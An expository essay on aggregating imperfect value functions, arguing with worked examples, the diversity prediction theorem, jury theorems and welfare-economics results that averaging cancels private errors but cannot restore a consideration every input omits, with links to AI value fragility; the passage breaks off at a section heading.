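# Shared omissions in value functions: what averaging cannot restore

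## Value functions, averaging and three kinds of error

A value function is a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how good it is. Economists, philosophers and people who build AI systems all work with the idea, and most would admit that nobody can write down the correct one. Suppose a hundred people or machines each have a flawed value function. Is the average of the hundred close to the correct one?

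Averaging removes much of the error when each account goes wrong in its own way. But the average still leaves out any consideration that every account leaves out, and it gives too much weight to anything that they all overweight.

### Terms

Suppose three siblings are choosing a care home for their mother. They visit six, and each sibling gives every home a mark out of ten. Each sibling's marks are a value function over six states, one for each home their mother could live in. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system whose values only approximate human ones. It starts from a value function that assigns a real number to every state of the world.

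A component (some papers say feature or attribute) is one thing a value function can be sensitive to, such as the food, the cleanliness or the length of the drive. Its weight is how much the score changes when the component changes. If the elder daughter takes three marks off a home for bad food and half a mark for a long drive, food has the greater weight in her function. The blog post *Value Stability and Aggregation* (jimrandomh, 2011) describes the same procedure for human values in general, which is to list desirable things, such as knowledge or the absence of poverty, score how well the world supplies each, weight the scores by importance, and combine them.

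When several value functions are combined into one, the originals are the inputs and the result is the aggregate. The siblings add their three marks for each home and divide by three, so their aggregate is an average. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, count any function from a list of individual judgments to a collective one as an aggregation rule. This also includes the median (the middle judgment) and dictatorship, where one fixed member's judgment always becomes the collective judgment.

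They also point out that an average is meaningful only on a scale that is not arbitrary. Temperature meets this condition, because averaging in Celsius and then converting to Fahrenheit gives the same answer as converting first. Averaging marks for care homes also requires a seven from one sibling to mean roughly the same as a seven from another. If only the brother marks out of a hundred, his marks will largely decide which home is chosen. jimrandomh similarly worried that one faulty fragment of a value function could produce numbers large enough to dominate the sum.

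An optimum is the feasible state with the highest score under a value function. For the siblings, it is the home with the best average mark among those that have a free room and that the family can afford. A proxy is a value function used in place of the true one. The siblings would be using a proxy if they skipped the visits and went by an inspector's star rating. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth lists familiar cases: people care about education and measure test scores, care about health and count steps, or care about welfare and track GDP. Neth calls a proxy that is sensitive to only some of the relevant components a subset proxy, and distinguishes it from a proxy that includes every component but gets the weights wrong.

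All of this assumes that there is a true value function, which the inputs can get wrong. Neth's model assumes less about that function than it may seem to, since it leaves the zero point and the unit free, as temperature scales do. Some critics deny that questions of value have true answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, a survey of results on majority voting, reply that whether they do depends on the question and on one's views in metaethics. Asking British voters whether they prefer EU membership invites a report of preference, while asking whether membership is better for the country seems to be asking about a fact. They also mention a middle view, on which the fact exists but is specific to the group. That view is enough here, because the siblings can be wrong about what is good for their mother even if nothing is good from a universal point of view.

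### The case for averaging

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a contest at an English livestock fair, where around 800 people had guessed the weight of an ox. Dietrich and List give the median guess as 1,207 pounds and the ox's weight as 1,198, an error of 0.75%. The typical guesser missed by far more. The mean had no error at all, according to *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022). Guesses that were too high offset guesses that were too low. A value function is in effect a list of such guesses, one for each state, so averaging value functions can cancel errors in the same way at every state.

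When error is measured as squared distance from the truth, the error of the average answer equals the average error of the individual answers minus a measure of how much the answers differ. Scott Page, who writes on collective judgment, calls this the diversity prediction theorem. The average therefore has a lower expected error than an answer picked at random, as the blog post *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains.

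The guarantee only compares an average with its own inputs, which may all be far from the truth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, objected in *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* that the formula is pure algebra and would hold just as well if one weighed the experts and read their weights as forecasts of the oil price. He also imagined a professor who tells a class that they have all missed the answer to a problem in the same direction, and who will dock each student the square root of their error. Under that penalty, a student does better, in expectation, to copy a random classmate than to hand in the class average. This result depends partly on the unusual penalty, since the average would do better under squared error, but it also requires everyone to err in the same direction, so that their errors don't offset each other.

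Another argument for averaging value functions has less to do with estimation. Suppose we take many different value functions, all compatible with what people have so far said they want, and look for the plan with the best average score. That plan will probably score well on most of the functions, because very low scores on some would pull down its average. If even one plausible function gives the plan a very low score, that is a good reason to go back and ask the people concerned. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who defends averaging in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, adds that this approach tolerates a fair amount of sloppiness, since getting some of the constants wrong tends to have little effect.

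Abram Demski disagrees in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. He argues that averaging value functions that are each not quite right produces another function that is not quite right. The pressure to hedge is also weak, because a search for the best average will accept an option that is terrible according to one function if it brings moderate gains on many others. Neither of them has settled the question, and much of the dispute is about how hard one can safely optimize an average when each of the right considerations appears in at least one of the functions.

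Armstrong, who defends averaging value functions, concedes that it does not help when all of them omit the same consideration. He writes that Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure) will always remain a problem if the inputs miss a key variable. His example is an AI system whose target includes only world GDP and human survival. No function of those two quantities responds to human happiness, so no average of such functions does either.

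### Private error, shared misweighting and shared omission

In the care home example, the brother saw one of the homes on a bright spring afternoon and gives gardens too much weight, while his younger sister went in the rain and gives them too little. These are private errors, mistakes that differ from input to input and so tend to cancel in an average.

All three siblings give too much weight to a smart entrance hall, because it is what every visitor sees first. This is a shared misweighting, in which all the inputs err in the same direction on a component, and so does their average. Adding a fourth sibling influenced by the same first impression would not correct the error.

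None of the three gives a home any marks for letting residents decide when to get up, though their mother would care about this a great deal. This is a shared omission, a component that matters but has zero weight in every input.

A concern is misweighted rather than omitted if even one person raises it. If only the younger sister had asked about mornings, the average would include her concern at a third of its strength. That is too little, but a home with a harsh enough morning regime could still lose because of it. With a hundred inputs, a concern raised by one person would have a hundredth of its strength. If nobody raises it, even the harshest regime has no effect on a home's mark. Misweighting is not always the milder error, though. Armstrong himself warns that if a mixture treats something necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, as one of many goods that can be traded,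 a maximiser may trade it away.

Nobody has an answer key for values, so we can't check how much of a real group's error about them is shared. For matters of fact, the shared part can be very large. Dietrich and Spiekermann trace it to common causes. Jurors hear the same witnesses and sit in the same hot room, and if an innocent defendant happens to look exactly like the murderer on the CCTV recording, most of them will reach the wrong verdict. Under assumptions that allow for such cases, adding jurors still makes a correct majority more likely, but the probability levels off below certainty.

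Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the shared part of the error directly. They had 15 openly available language models, most of them small, estimate quantities that one can only guess at, and they averaged the answers of up to thirty copies of the same model. Averaging thirty copies reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single copy. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%. The copies had not influenced one another, and on any given question their deviations from the model's usual answer were uncorrelated, but the usual answer itself was wrong, so all the copies shared its error. Three rounds of debate between the copies cut the spread of their answers by 93% but did not change the shared error.

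The results for mixtures of different models matter more than those for thirty copies of one model, which may seem an unfair test of averaging. No mixture did better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The 15 models' overall biases were mostly in the same direction, and pooling did not reduce them at all.

Better models do not obviously solve the problem of shared error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at about 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of accurate models overlap more than those of weak ones, and that errors also overlap more between models from the same developer. GPT-4o is now an old model, and these tests all measure factual judgment, so the figures do not carry over to values.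 But with values too, members of a group can answer separately and still share most of their error.

### How a component goes missing from every input

An omission is shared when something keeps the same component out of everybody's account. Three situations seem especially likely to cause this. A new kind of being may appear, whose interests nobody has had occasion to weigh. Circumstances may become so unfamiliar that something that never used to vary, and so never needed a weight, begins to vary. And people may hold a value so securely that they rarely put it into words, so it will be missing from any list or survey that relies on what they say. Mornings at the care home are an example of this third situation, because the siblings have got up when they liked all their adult lives and did not think to look for that freedom.

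Careful drafting can prevent only some omissions. Cross and colleagues cite earlier work on contracts, where the parties often have no practical way to identify every circumstance that could arise. Armstrong, in a passage that Demski quotes, grants that some human uncertainty about values may be missing from every AI system's model because it is "currently unknown and unimaginable to us". Omissions also occur because some things are hard to measure, which is Neth's main reason for taking subset proxies seriously. People who rely on the same instruments will tend to leave out the same things.

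### Two separate claims

The thesis has two parts, and they stand on different footings.

Averaging cannot restore what all the inputs lack. If two homes differ only in that one wakes its residents at six, and none of the siblings considers waking time, each sibling gives both homes the same mark. The homes then have the same average, and they would also tie under the median or any other rule that uses only the siblings' marks. A talk with their mother would fill the gap by changing the marks that go into the average.

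The other part is about optimisation, and says that seeking the state that the aggregate scores highest may be disastrous. Its strong form is the fragility of value, Yudkowsky's claim that a future optimised hard for slightly wrong values would contain little or nothing of worth. Arithmetic alone cannot settle whether this is true, because it depends on which states are feasible. The claim about averaging can be true where the claim about disaster is false. In a simple example from Neth, two goods have the same price and share one budget, and the true value function gives the second good twice the weight of the first. Optimising a proxy that gives the first good no weight puts as much of the budget as possible into the second. This is also the best allocation by the true function, so the omission does no harm.

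In the care home example, the effect of the omission depends on whether the siblings' averaged score is used to choose an existing home or to design a new one. Nobody designed the six existing homes around the siblings' marks, so their rules about mornings vary more or less by chance, and the home with the top mark may well be a relaxed one. But suppose a developer uses the same score to build a new home with the highest possible mark on a fixed budget. Letting thirty residents get up when they please takes staff time. The score still omits this freedom, so the developer gains marks by cutting the staff time and spending the money on the food and the entrance hall.

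## Mathematical results on what averaging removes and what it keeps

Five planners are choosing a plan for a new town. The true value of a plan is the sum of its comfort, freedom and variety, each scored from 0 to 10. Plan A scores 6 on all three, so its true value is 18. Plan C scores 8 on comfort, 8 on freedom and 0 on variety, for a total of 16, so A is better.

All five planners leave variety out, and they disagree about how to weight the other two components. The table shows their weights and the resulting scores. It includes a plan B, which has the same variety as A but four fewer points of freedom and three more of comfort.

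| Weights on comfort, freedom, variety | Plan A (6, 6, 6) | Plan B (9, 2, 6) | Plan C (8, 8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner 1: 1.3, 0.7, 0 | 12 | 13.1 | 16 |
| Planner 2: 0.7, 1.3, 0 | 12 | 8.9 | 16 |
| Planner 3: 1.2, 0.8, 0 | 12 | 12.4 | 16 |
| Planner 4: 0.8, 1.2, 0 | 12 | 9.6 | 16 |
| Planner 5: 1, 1, 0 | 12 | 11 | 16 |
| Average: 1, 1, 0 | 12 | 11 | 16 |
| True value: 1, 1, 1 | 18 | 17 | 16 |

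Only planner 5 has the right weights on comfort and freedom, but the average of all five is exactly right on both. Planners 1 and 3 overweight comfort and rank B above A. The average puts A ahead by one point, which is the true margin.

The average also wrongly puts C ahead of A, by 16 to 12. Comparing the planners' scores would not reveal this mistake, because all five score A at 12 and C at 16. Their scores match because each planner's weights add up to 2 and each plan has as much comfort as freedom. Anyone who looked for errors only where the planners disagree would study plan B and overlook plan C.

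Suppose some of the planners give variety its correct weight of 1, and so score A at 18 and C at 16. If three of the five do so, A's average rises to 15.6, still below C's 16. If four do, it reaches 16.8 and A wins. The average can therefore rank C above A even when most planners weight variety correctly, because A's six points of variety outweigh C's four-point lead on comfort and freedom only when the average weight on variety exceeds two thirds.

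The number of planners who must include variety depends on the rule the group uses. Under the median, three are enough, since the middle score for A is then 18. If the group ranks plans by their lowest score, all five must include variety. If any planner may veto a plan, one who finds C intolerable can stop it. But if no planner includes variety, the choice of rule makes no difference.

### Why no rule for combining scores can fill the gap

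The proof is short. Take two states, s and t, that differ only in the omitted component, and write uᵢ(s) for the score that input i gives to s. Since no input's score changes when that component changes, uᵢ(s) = uᵢ(t) for every i. Let F be any rule that turns the list of a state's scores into one collective result. Then

F(u₁(s), …, uₙ(s)) = F(u₁(t), …, uₙ(t)),

because F has the same numbers to work on in both cases.

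The result holds for any F, including the mean, the median, the minimum and a veto on any plan below a cutoff. It also holds for rules that first rescale each input to run from 0 to 1 or turn scores into rankings, because equal scores stay equal when rescaled and tie when ranked. A rule that penalises disagreement cannot separate the two towns either, because the spread is calculated from the same scores. Breaking the tie with a coin toss would pick the dull town as often as the varied one.

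jimrandomh, in looking for aggregation rules that survive mistakes, sorted the possible mistakes in a piece of a value function into five kinds. A piece may be missing, or spurious, or noisy. It may produce far larger numbers than anyone expected, or it may meet a situation in which it applies a very different number of times than expected. A veto rule limits the damage from a piece whose numbers explode, but it fails where every course of action is objectionable and there is no time to stop and ask a human. The post's ideal is to specify every value several times from different angles, so that no single bug is fatal. That is good protection against a value missing from some of the versions. By the proof above, it is no protection against a value missing from all of them.

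The result applies to rules that use only the scores. If one planner writes "won't people get bored?" in the margin, the group can act on information that isn't in anyone's scores. The proof also holds everything else fixed while the omitted component changes. In practice, components often change together, so an aggregate that omits one can still reflect it through the others.

### The diversity prediction theorem

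Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem gives the exact amount of error that averaging removes. Let θ be the true answer, xᵢ the answer of input i, and c the average of the answers. Then

(c − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − c)².

The left side is the squared error of the average. The right side is the average squared error of the inputs minus their variance, which Page calls diversity. The equation follows from writing each error xᵢ − θ as (xᵢ − c) + (c − θ), squaring it, and averaging over the inputs. The cross term drops out because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

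The planners' weights on comfort are 1.3, 0.7, 1.2, 0.8 and 1, and the true weight is 1. Their squared errors are 0.09, 0.09, 0.04, 0.04 and 0, which average 0.052. The variance of the weights is also 0.052, so the error of their average is zero. The calculation for freedom is the same. Every planner gives variety a weight of 0 when the true weight is 1, so the average squared error is 1. The variance is zero, so averaging the five weights removes none of the error.

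A shared misweighting falls between these cases. Suppose all five had weighted comfort 0.3 higher than they did. The average squared error would be 0.142 and the variance would still be 0.052. The difference, 0.09, is the square of their shared 0.3 error.

Making a group more diverse can make its average less accurate, which is one reason for caution about seeking diversity for its own sake. Page, in *Making the Difference*, an article on diversity in business, calls it a mathematical fact that diversity matters just as much as accuracy in predictive tasks. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a critique of Page's results, objects that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in the theorem. Suppose planner 5 changes the weight on variety from 0 to 1. The variance, which measures the group's diversity, rises from 0 to 0.16, and the squared error of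 the average falls from 1 to 0.64. If planner 5 instead changes the weight to −1, treating variety as undesirable, the variance is again 0.16, but the squared error rises from 1 to 1.44. Changing an input to make the group more diverse also changes the average individual error, and can raise it by more than the diversity subtracts.

The exact equation requires squared error, but the weaker guarantee, that the average does better in expectation than an input picked at random, holds more widely. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* explains that this guarantee holds if the measure of error is strictly convex in the answer, which roughly means each further step away from the truth adds more error than the last. Under the square-root penalty in *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, each further step adds less, which is why the students there did better to copy a random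 classmate than to use the average.

### Correlated errors

The theorem describes a given set of inputs after the fact. To know what will happen as a group grows, we need to know how its members' errors are related. Suppose each of n errors has mean zero and variance s², and each pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their sum is made up of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

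s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

If r is zero, this is s²/n, which approaches zero as n grows. If r is positive, only the second term shrinks, and the variance never falls below rs². With s² = 1 and r = 0.25, five inputs bring the variance down to 0.4, twenty to about 0.29 and a hundred to about 0.26. Four independent inputs would bring it to 0.25, the lower limit for any number of these correlated ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models. At that correlation, averaging any number of inputs reduces the variance no more than about 1.3 independent inputs would.

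We can think of each error as the sum of a shared part and a private part. The correlation r is then the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part, and the floor rs² is the variance of the shared part.

The formula assumes that errors are zero on average. In his lecture slides, Page gives a fuller version, in which the expected squared error of a crowd is the square of its average bias, plus the average variance divided by n, plus (n − 1)/n times the average covariance. The planners' error on variety belongs entirely in the bias term, because each planner is off by exactly −1 and their errors don't vary. One could instead treat the planners' culture as a random draw from many possible cultures, some of which prize variety. The same error would then count under covariance, because all the planners share it. Under either description, recruiting more planners from the same culture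 does not change the error.

### Jurors who share the same evidence

Majority votes behave similarly. Under Condorcet's classical jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, if each juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the votes are independent given the facts, the probability of a correct majority approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each of 101 jurors has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

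Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the classical jury theorem describes jurors who each find their own independent item of evidence. In a courtroom, the facts produce one body of evidence, and all the jurors base their votes on it. That evidence can be misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would infer that the evidence was badly misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit as well. If the votes were independent given the facts, the first ten would not change your prediction of the eleventh.

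Their model therefore makes the votes independent given the evidence. It defines the ideal vote as the one a perfect interpreter of the evidence would cast without knowing the facts, and it assumes each juror has a better-than-even chance of matching that vote. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority matches the ideal vote approaches 1, so the probability that the majority is correct approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence is not misleading 90% of the time and each juror reads it correctly 60% of the time, a majority of 101 jurors is right about 88% of the time and a majority of ten million is right 90% of the time.

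The limit also affects how much confidence a unanimous verdict can justify. Suppose guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, and the evidence points to the correct verdict nine times in ten, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. A unanimous guilty vote from an arbitrarily large jury then justifies 90% confidence in guilt, so a court that requires 95% could never convict on the vote alone.

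Earlier models had already dropped independence by adding opinion leaders or schools of thought. In those models, a larger jury still approached certainty, though more slowly, as long as the votes were not too highly correlated. A shared body of evidence lowers the limit itself, even if no juror has seen all of it. Dietrich and List (2002), in a draft with the same title, let some jurors miss the defendant's smile, and the result holds as long as everything each juror knows comes from the same pool of evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann consider such limits normal, and their survey finds that the conclusion that huge groups are infallible is incorrect in almost all real applications.

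Dietrich and List write about yes-or-no questions of fact, so applying their model to values is an analogy. I think the analogy is close if the planners all grew up in towns that never lacked variety.

Their shared experience would then give them no reason to plan for variety, and adding planners from the same background would only bring the group closer to the best interpretation of that experience. A planner who had lived somewhere monotonous would bring separate evidence.

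### Rare values and absent values

A larger sample is more likely to include a value that few people hold, but no sample can include a value that nobody in the population holds. Suppose 1% of a large population gives variety its full weight of 1 and everyone else gives it 0. A random sample of 100 people misses all of the 1% with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With 500 people, the probability falls to about 0.007, and 299 people are enough for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

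Finding a rare value does not give it much influence, though. As the sample grows, its average weight on variety settles near 0.01. In the choice between A and C, that adds 0.06 points to A, far short of the more than four required. A large sample includes the rare value but still dilutes it, and more sampling will not change this because 0.01 is the correct average for that population.

A weight of 0.01 can still decide some cases. If one plan scores (8, 8, 6) and another (8, 8, 0), any positive weight on variety picks the first, while a weight of zero leaves a tie. A rare value can also be found in the individual scores, which an absent value cannot. Somebody who reads through 500 of them will find about five people who rank A above C, and can ask them why.

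### What it costs to add the missing value by hand

Someone combining the planners' scores might notice the gap and want to add variety to the aggregate directly. This is consistent with the proof about scores, because the person is using information from outside the scores. Two results from welfare economics show that adding variety this way involves a trade-off.

John Harsanyi published the first of these results in 1955. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. Each individual, and society as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Pareto indifference is the condition that if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too. Harsanyi's conclusion, as stated in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon,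 2015), is that Pareto indifference holds if and only if society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the sum comes from by dividing fruit between two people. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a fair coin decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like and which gets a coconut. Each lottery gives Ann a 50% chance of an apple and Bob a 50% chance of a strawberry, so both are indifferent between the lotteries. By Pareto indifference, society is indifferent too. If two coconuts count as zero, then the social value of pleasing both people equals the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob.

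In the example's first lottery, Ann and Bob always do equally well, while in the second, one of them always does worse than the other. Somebody who cares about equality of outcomes would choose the first, but the condition doesn't allow society to take equality into account, because it appears in neither person's utility.

Averaging cannot restore variety either, because each planner's utility is a weighted sum of comfort and freedom, and so is any weighted sum of the planners' utilities. This remains true with negative weights, which Pareto indifference alone allows. If two towns differ only in variety, all five planners are indifferent between them, so Pareto indifference requires the aggregate to be indifferent too, regardless of what its author knows.

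Harsanyi's first proof was faulty, according to Coulhon and Mongin (1989), who supplied a general one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add that the first proof relied on an unstated assumption that different people's outcomes can be freely recombined, which later proofs do not need. The remaining disputes are about the premises. Some philosophers accept the Pareto principle for certain outcomes but reject it for gambles, while others reject the axioms of expected utility. The theorem also requires people to agree about probabilities. Danan and colleagues note that this kind of aggregation becomes impossible if individuals act on their own differing beliefs. The theorem would therefore not cover planners who disagreed about what a plan would lead to as well as how good it would be.

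Danan and colleagues also extend the theorem to people who cannot rank every pair of options. Suppose planner 5 is undecided between a weight of 0 and a weight of 1 on variety. If two towns differ only in variety, this planner now prefers the more varied one, because it is equally good at a weight of 0 and better at a weight of 1. Planner 5 cannot rank A against C, so C no longer has unanimous support. An aggregate may then rank A first without violating any Pareto condition, even though only one planner is undecided about variety and none is convinced that it matters.

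The second result is a theorem from Kaplow and Shavell's *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001). A method is non-welfarist if its assessments depend on anything besides the effects on individuals' utilities. Their example is the principle that the punishment should fit the crime. If two legal systems give every person identical utility, but punishments fit crimes in only one of them, anyone who holds the principle ranks that system higher. Kaplow and Shavell prove that any non-welfarist method that is continuous in at least one good must sometimes rank one state above another that every individual strictly prefers.

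All five planners are indifferent between a town at (6, 6, 6) and a town at (6, 6, 0), which differ only in variety. If the aggregate gives variety a weight of only 0.01, it ranks the first town higher by 0.06. If the second town's comfort then rises by 0.05, every planner strictly prefers the second town, but the aggregate still ranks the first one higher, by 0.01. Continuity guarantees that some improvement is small enough to leave the aggregate's ranking unchanged. An author could avoid the conflict by using variety only to break exact ties, but then it would almost never affect a decision.

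Commenting on the paper, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) objected that the result does not apply to every non-welfarist principle. In social choice theory, welfarism also requires combining utilities by the same rule in every possible society, so a rule might be purely welfarist within each society and still vary between societies for reasons unrelated to utility. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but replied that this was irrelevant to their purpose, since the principles they had in mind apply within a single society. Both sides accept the theorem for one fixed set of utilities, which is all that the planners' case requires.

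Kaplow and Shavell conclude that anyone who accepts the Pareto principle must give up non-welfarist principles. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* draws a similar conclusion about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. The post argues that even readers who dislike adding up utilities should accept doing so, because any alternative can lead the system to a choice that is bad for everyone.

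The planners' case can support the opposite conclusion. All five planners prefer C, but A is better. Any aggregate that ranks A above C has to override their unanimous preference, so a person who believes that all the inputs share an omission has a reason to reject the Pareto principle for those inputs.

Which lesson is right depends on what the inputs measure. The principle is most attractive when a person's utility measures how well their life actually goes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, following the philosopher John Broome, read Harsanyi's theorem this way, as a claim about what is good for people rather than what they prefer. If the townspeople would be miserable without variety, variety is already part of their utility in this sense, and an aggregate that includes it overrides only their mistaken opinions. The principle has much less force when the inputs are fallible judgments about what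 is good. Even on Broome's reading, the principle leaves out any being whose welfare is not among the input utilities.

### When an included component stands in for the missing one

An aggregate that gives variety no weight can still rank plans correctly if variety happens to rise and fall with something that has weight. Going from A to C gains four points of comfort and freedom but loses six points of variety. If the loss had been three, C would have been worth 19 and the planners would have been right to choose it. Omitting variety changes the ranking of two plans only if variety moves in the opposite direction from the total of the other values, and by a larger amount.

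Suppose every available plan has equal comfort and variety, perhaps because both come from a busy high street. The true value is then twice the comfort plus the freedom, while the planners' average is still comfort plus freedom, so omitting variety has the same effect as underweighting comfort. This is a milder fault, but it can still lead to a wrong choice. A plan with comfort 8 and freedom 4 is truly worth 20 but scores 12 on the planners' average, while a plan with comfort 5 and freedom 8 is worth 18 but scores 13.

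The planners could correct this without thinking of variety by doubling the weight on comfort. People who learned their weights in towns with busy high streets might well have done so. Their rankings would be perfect as long as comfort and variety moved together. But they would score A at 18 and C at 24, preferring the wrong plan by a wider margin than the original five.

Most links are looser than this. If variety tends to rise with the score, picking the higher-scoring plan will raise variety on average. If variety competes with comfort for the same money, the link is reversed, and picking by score will tend to reduce variety. The link also has to hold among the plans on offer. A link that planners observed in existing towns may not hold in a town designed for the highest possible score.

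## Thought experiments that remove one value from an otherwise complete set

Because the five planners left out variety, they chose a plan worth 16 by the true value function over one worth 18, which is a small loss. Yudkowsky thinks an omission like theirs could make the future lose nearly all its value. In *Value is Fragile*, a blog post from January 2009, he claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human values reliably and in detail. He doesn't mind if that future is strange, and a galaxy full of creatures who look nothing like us and trade in goods we can't imagine is roughly what he expects if things go right. He worries that the future will be dull, and he illustrates this with three imaginary minds that each have nearly all human values.

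### Three minds with one value missing

In one thought experiment, a mind has every human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds a single highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time, across all the space it can reach. There may be nothing wrong with the experience itself, and anyone might be glad to have it once.

Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but has done none of these things. It has become its own experience machine, the device in a well-known philosophical thought experiment that simulates the experiences of a good life.

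The last mind, by contrast, values real discoveries but not anyone's experience of them, so it keeps making discoveries in a universe with nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him to some extent.

Yudkowsky adds that losing some single values would destroy all value and losing others would not, a qualification people often forget. He claims only that there is more than one of the destructive kind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that readers easily conclude more broadly that extreme optimization for any slightly wrong value function tends to end somewhere worthless. Yudkowsky has at times encouraged this conclusion. Carlsmith quotes him as writing that if you start to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI makes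 from it falls off rapidly. The three minds are no evidence for this broader claim, because each has lost a whole value and kept the rest intact.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind without boredom would not notice its mistake and rewrite its values, because changing for the better requires a criterion of what is better. This mind lacks the criterion by which the replayed experience would count as bad. It reviews its values using values that don't include boredom, so it finds nothing to correct.

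### Why one omission could cost so much

The planners' true value function is a sum to which variety adds at most ten points, so planners who choose by comfort and freedom alone can lose at most ten points by ignoring variety. Yudkowsky's cases need a different structure, in which the absence of one good makes the others worthless.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) propose such a structure in *No Easy Eutopia*, which examines how hard it would be for humanity to reach a future close to the best one available. They suggest treating the value of a future as a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Suppose that the true value of a town is its comfort times its freedom times its variety. Plan A, which scores 6 on each, is then worth 216, and plan C, which scores 8, 8 and 0, is worth nothing. Planners who forget variety multiply only the other two scores, giving C 64 and A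 36. They make the same mistake as before and choose C, but this time the plan they choose has no value at all.

Their toy model shows how hard it is to score well when value is the product of several factors. It multiplies five factors, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. A future that beats three quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one that beats 999 in 1,000 scores about 0.48. They compare this to a person with money, friends and good physical health but severe depression, whose life may be much closer to the median than to the best.

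Moorhouse and MacAskill also define losing "most" of the value precisely. One future is more than twice as good as another if an even gamble between the better future and near-term human extinction is preferable to having the worse one for certain. So the mind without boredom has lost most of the value only if you would rather take an even gamble between the best feasible future and extinction than accept its endless replay. Some people would refuse that gamble. Carlsmith points out that a decent number of people, including several of his friends, hold ethical views on which endless repetition of the best experience, or an experience machine, is fine. If they are right, the first two minds have omitted nothing that matters.

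One of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples of a possible moral catastrophe is a future made up almost entirely of identical lives, each optimized for wellbeing. That future would lose almost all its value if diversity of life is morally important, which they leave open.

### A hundred specifications

Yudkowsky's cases each involve one mind with one set of values. To see what averaging would do, suppose the true value function has 100 components and 100 people each write a specification of it. Each person gets 99 components exactly right and forgets one.

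If each of the hundred specifications omits a different component, each component appears in 99 of them, and the average gives it 99% of its proper weight. When the true value function is the sum of its components, the average is that function multiplied by 0.99. It therefore ranks every pair of outcomes correctly and has the same optimum as the true function, however hard anyone optimizes it.

If all 100 people forget boredom, the average of their specifications gives full weight to the other 99 components and none to boredom. It is identical to each person's specification, although no one did worse than before.

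Page's diversity prediction theorem quantifies the difference. If every true weight is 1 and error is the sum of squared errors over the components, each specification has an error of 1, whichever component it lacks. If 100 specifications each lack a different component, their variance is 0.99 and their average has an error of 0.01. If they all lack the same component, the average still has an error of 1, as it did when all five planners left out variety.

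These figures are for a sum of components, but a single omission was so destructive because the components were multiplied. The contrast between differing and shared omissions also holds for a product. Suppose a fixed budget has to cover all 100 components and the true value is their product, so the best plan is to split the budget evenly. Each specification multiplies the 99 components it includes. If each specification omits a different component, a plan that spends nothing on boredom scores zero on the 99 specifications that include boredom. On the one that omits it, the plan scores about 2.7 times as high as the even split because there is more money for everything else. Averaged over all 100 specifications, that is less than 3% of the even split's score, so the average is highest for the even split. If all the specifications omit boredom, the average is highest for a plan that spends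 nothing on it, and the true value of that plan is zero.

Real omissions may overlap in their effects. Suppose we average the scores that Yudkowsky's three minds give to a universe that replays one ecstatic moment in which somebody makes a real discovery. The mind without boredom is content with it. The mind that values only feelings probably is too, since the moment feels new every time. Only the third mind marks it down, because it still has boredom and gives no weight to how the moment feels. Two minds with seemingly quite different omissions accept the same bad outcome, so a group whose members each omit something different may be less well protected than its size suggests.

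### Whether a learned value function would forget boredom

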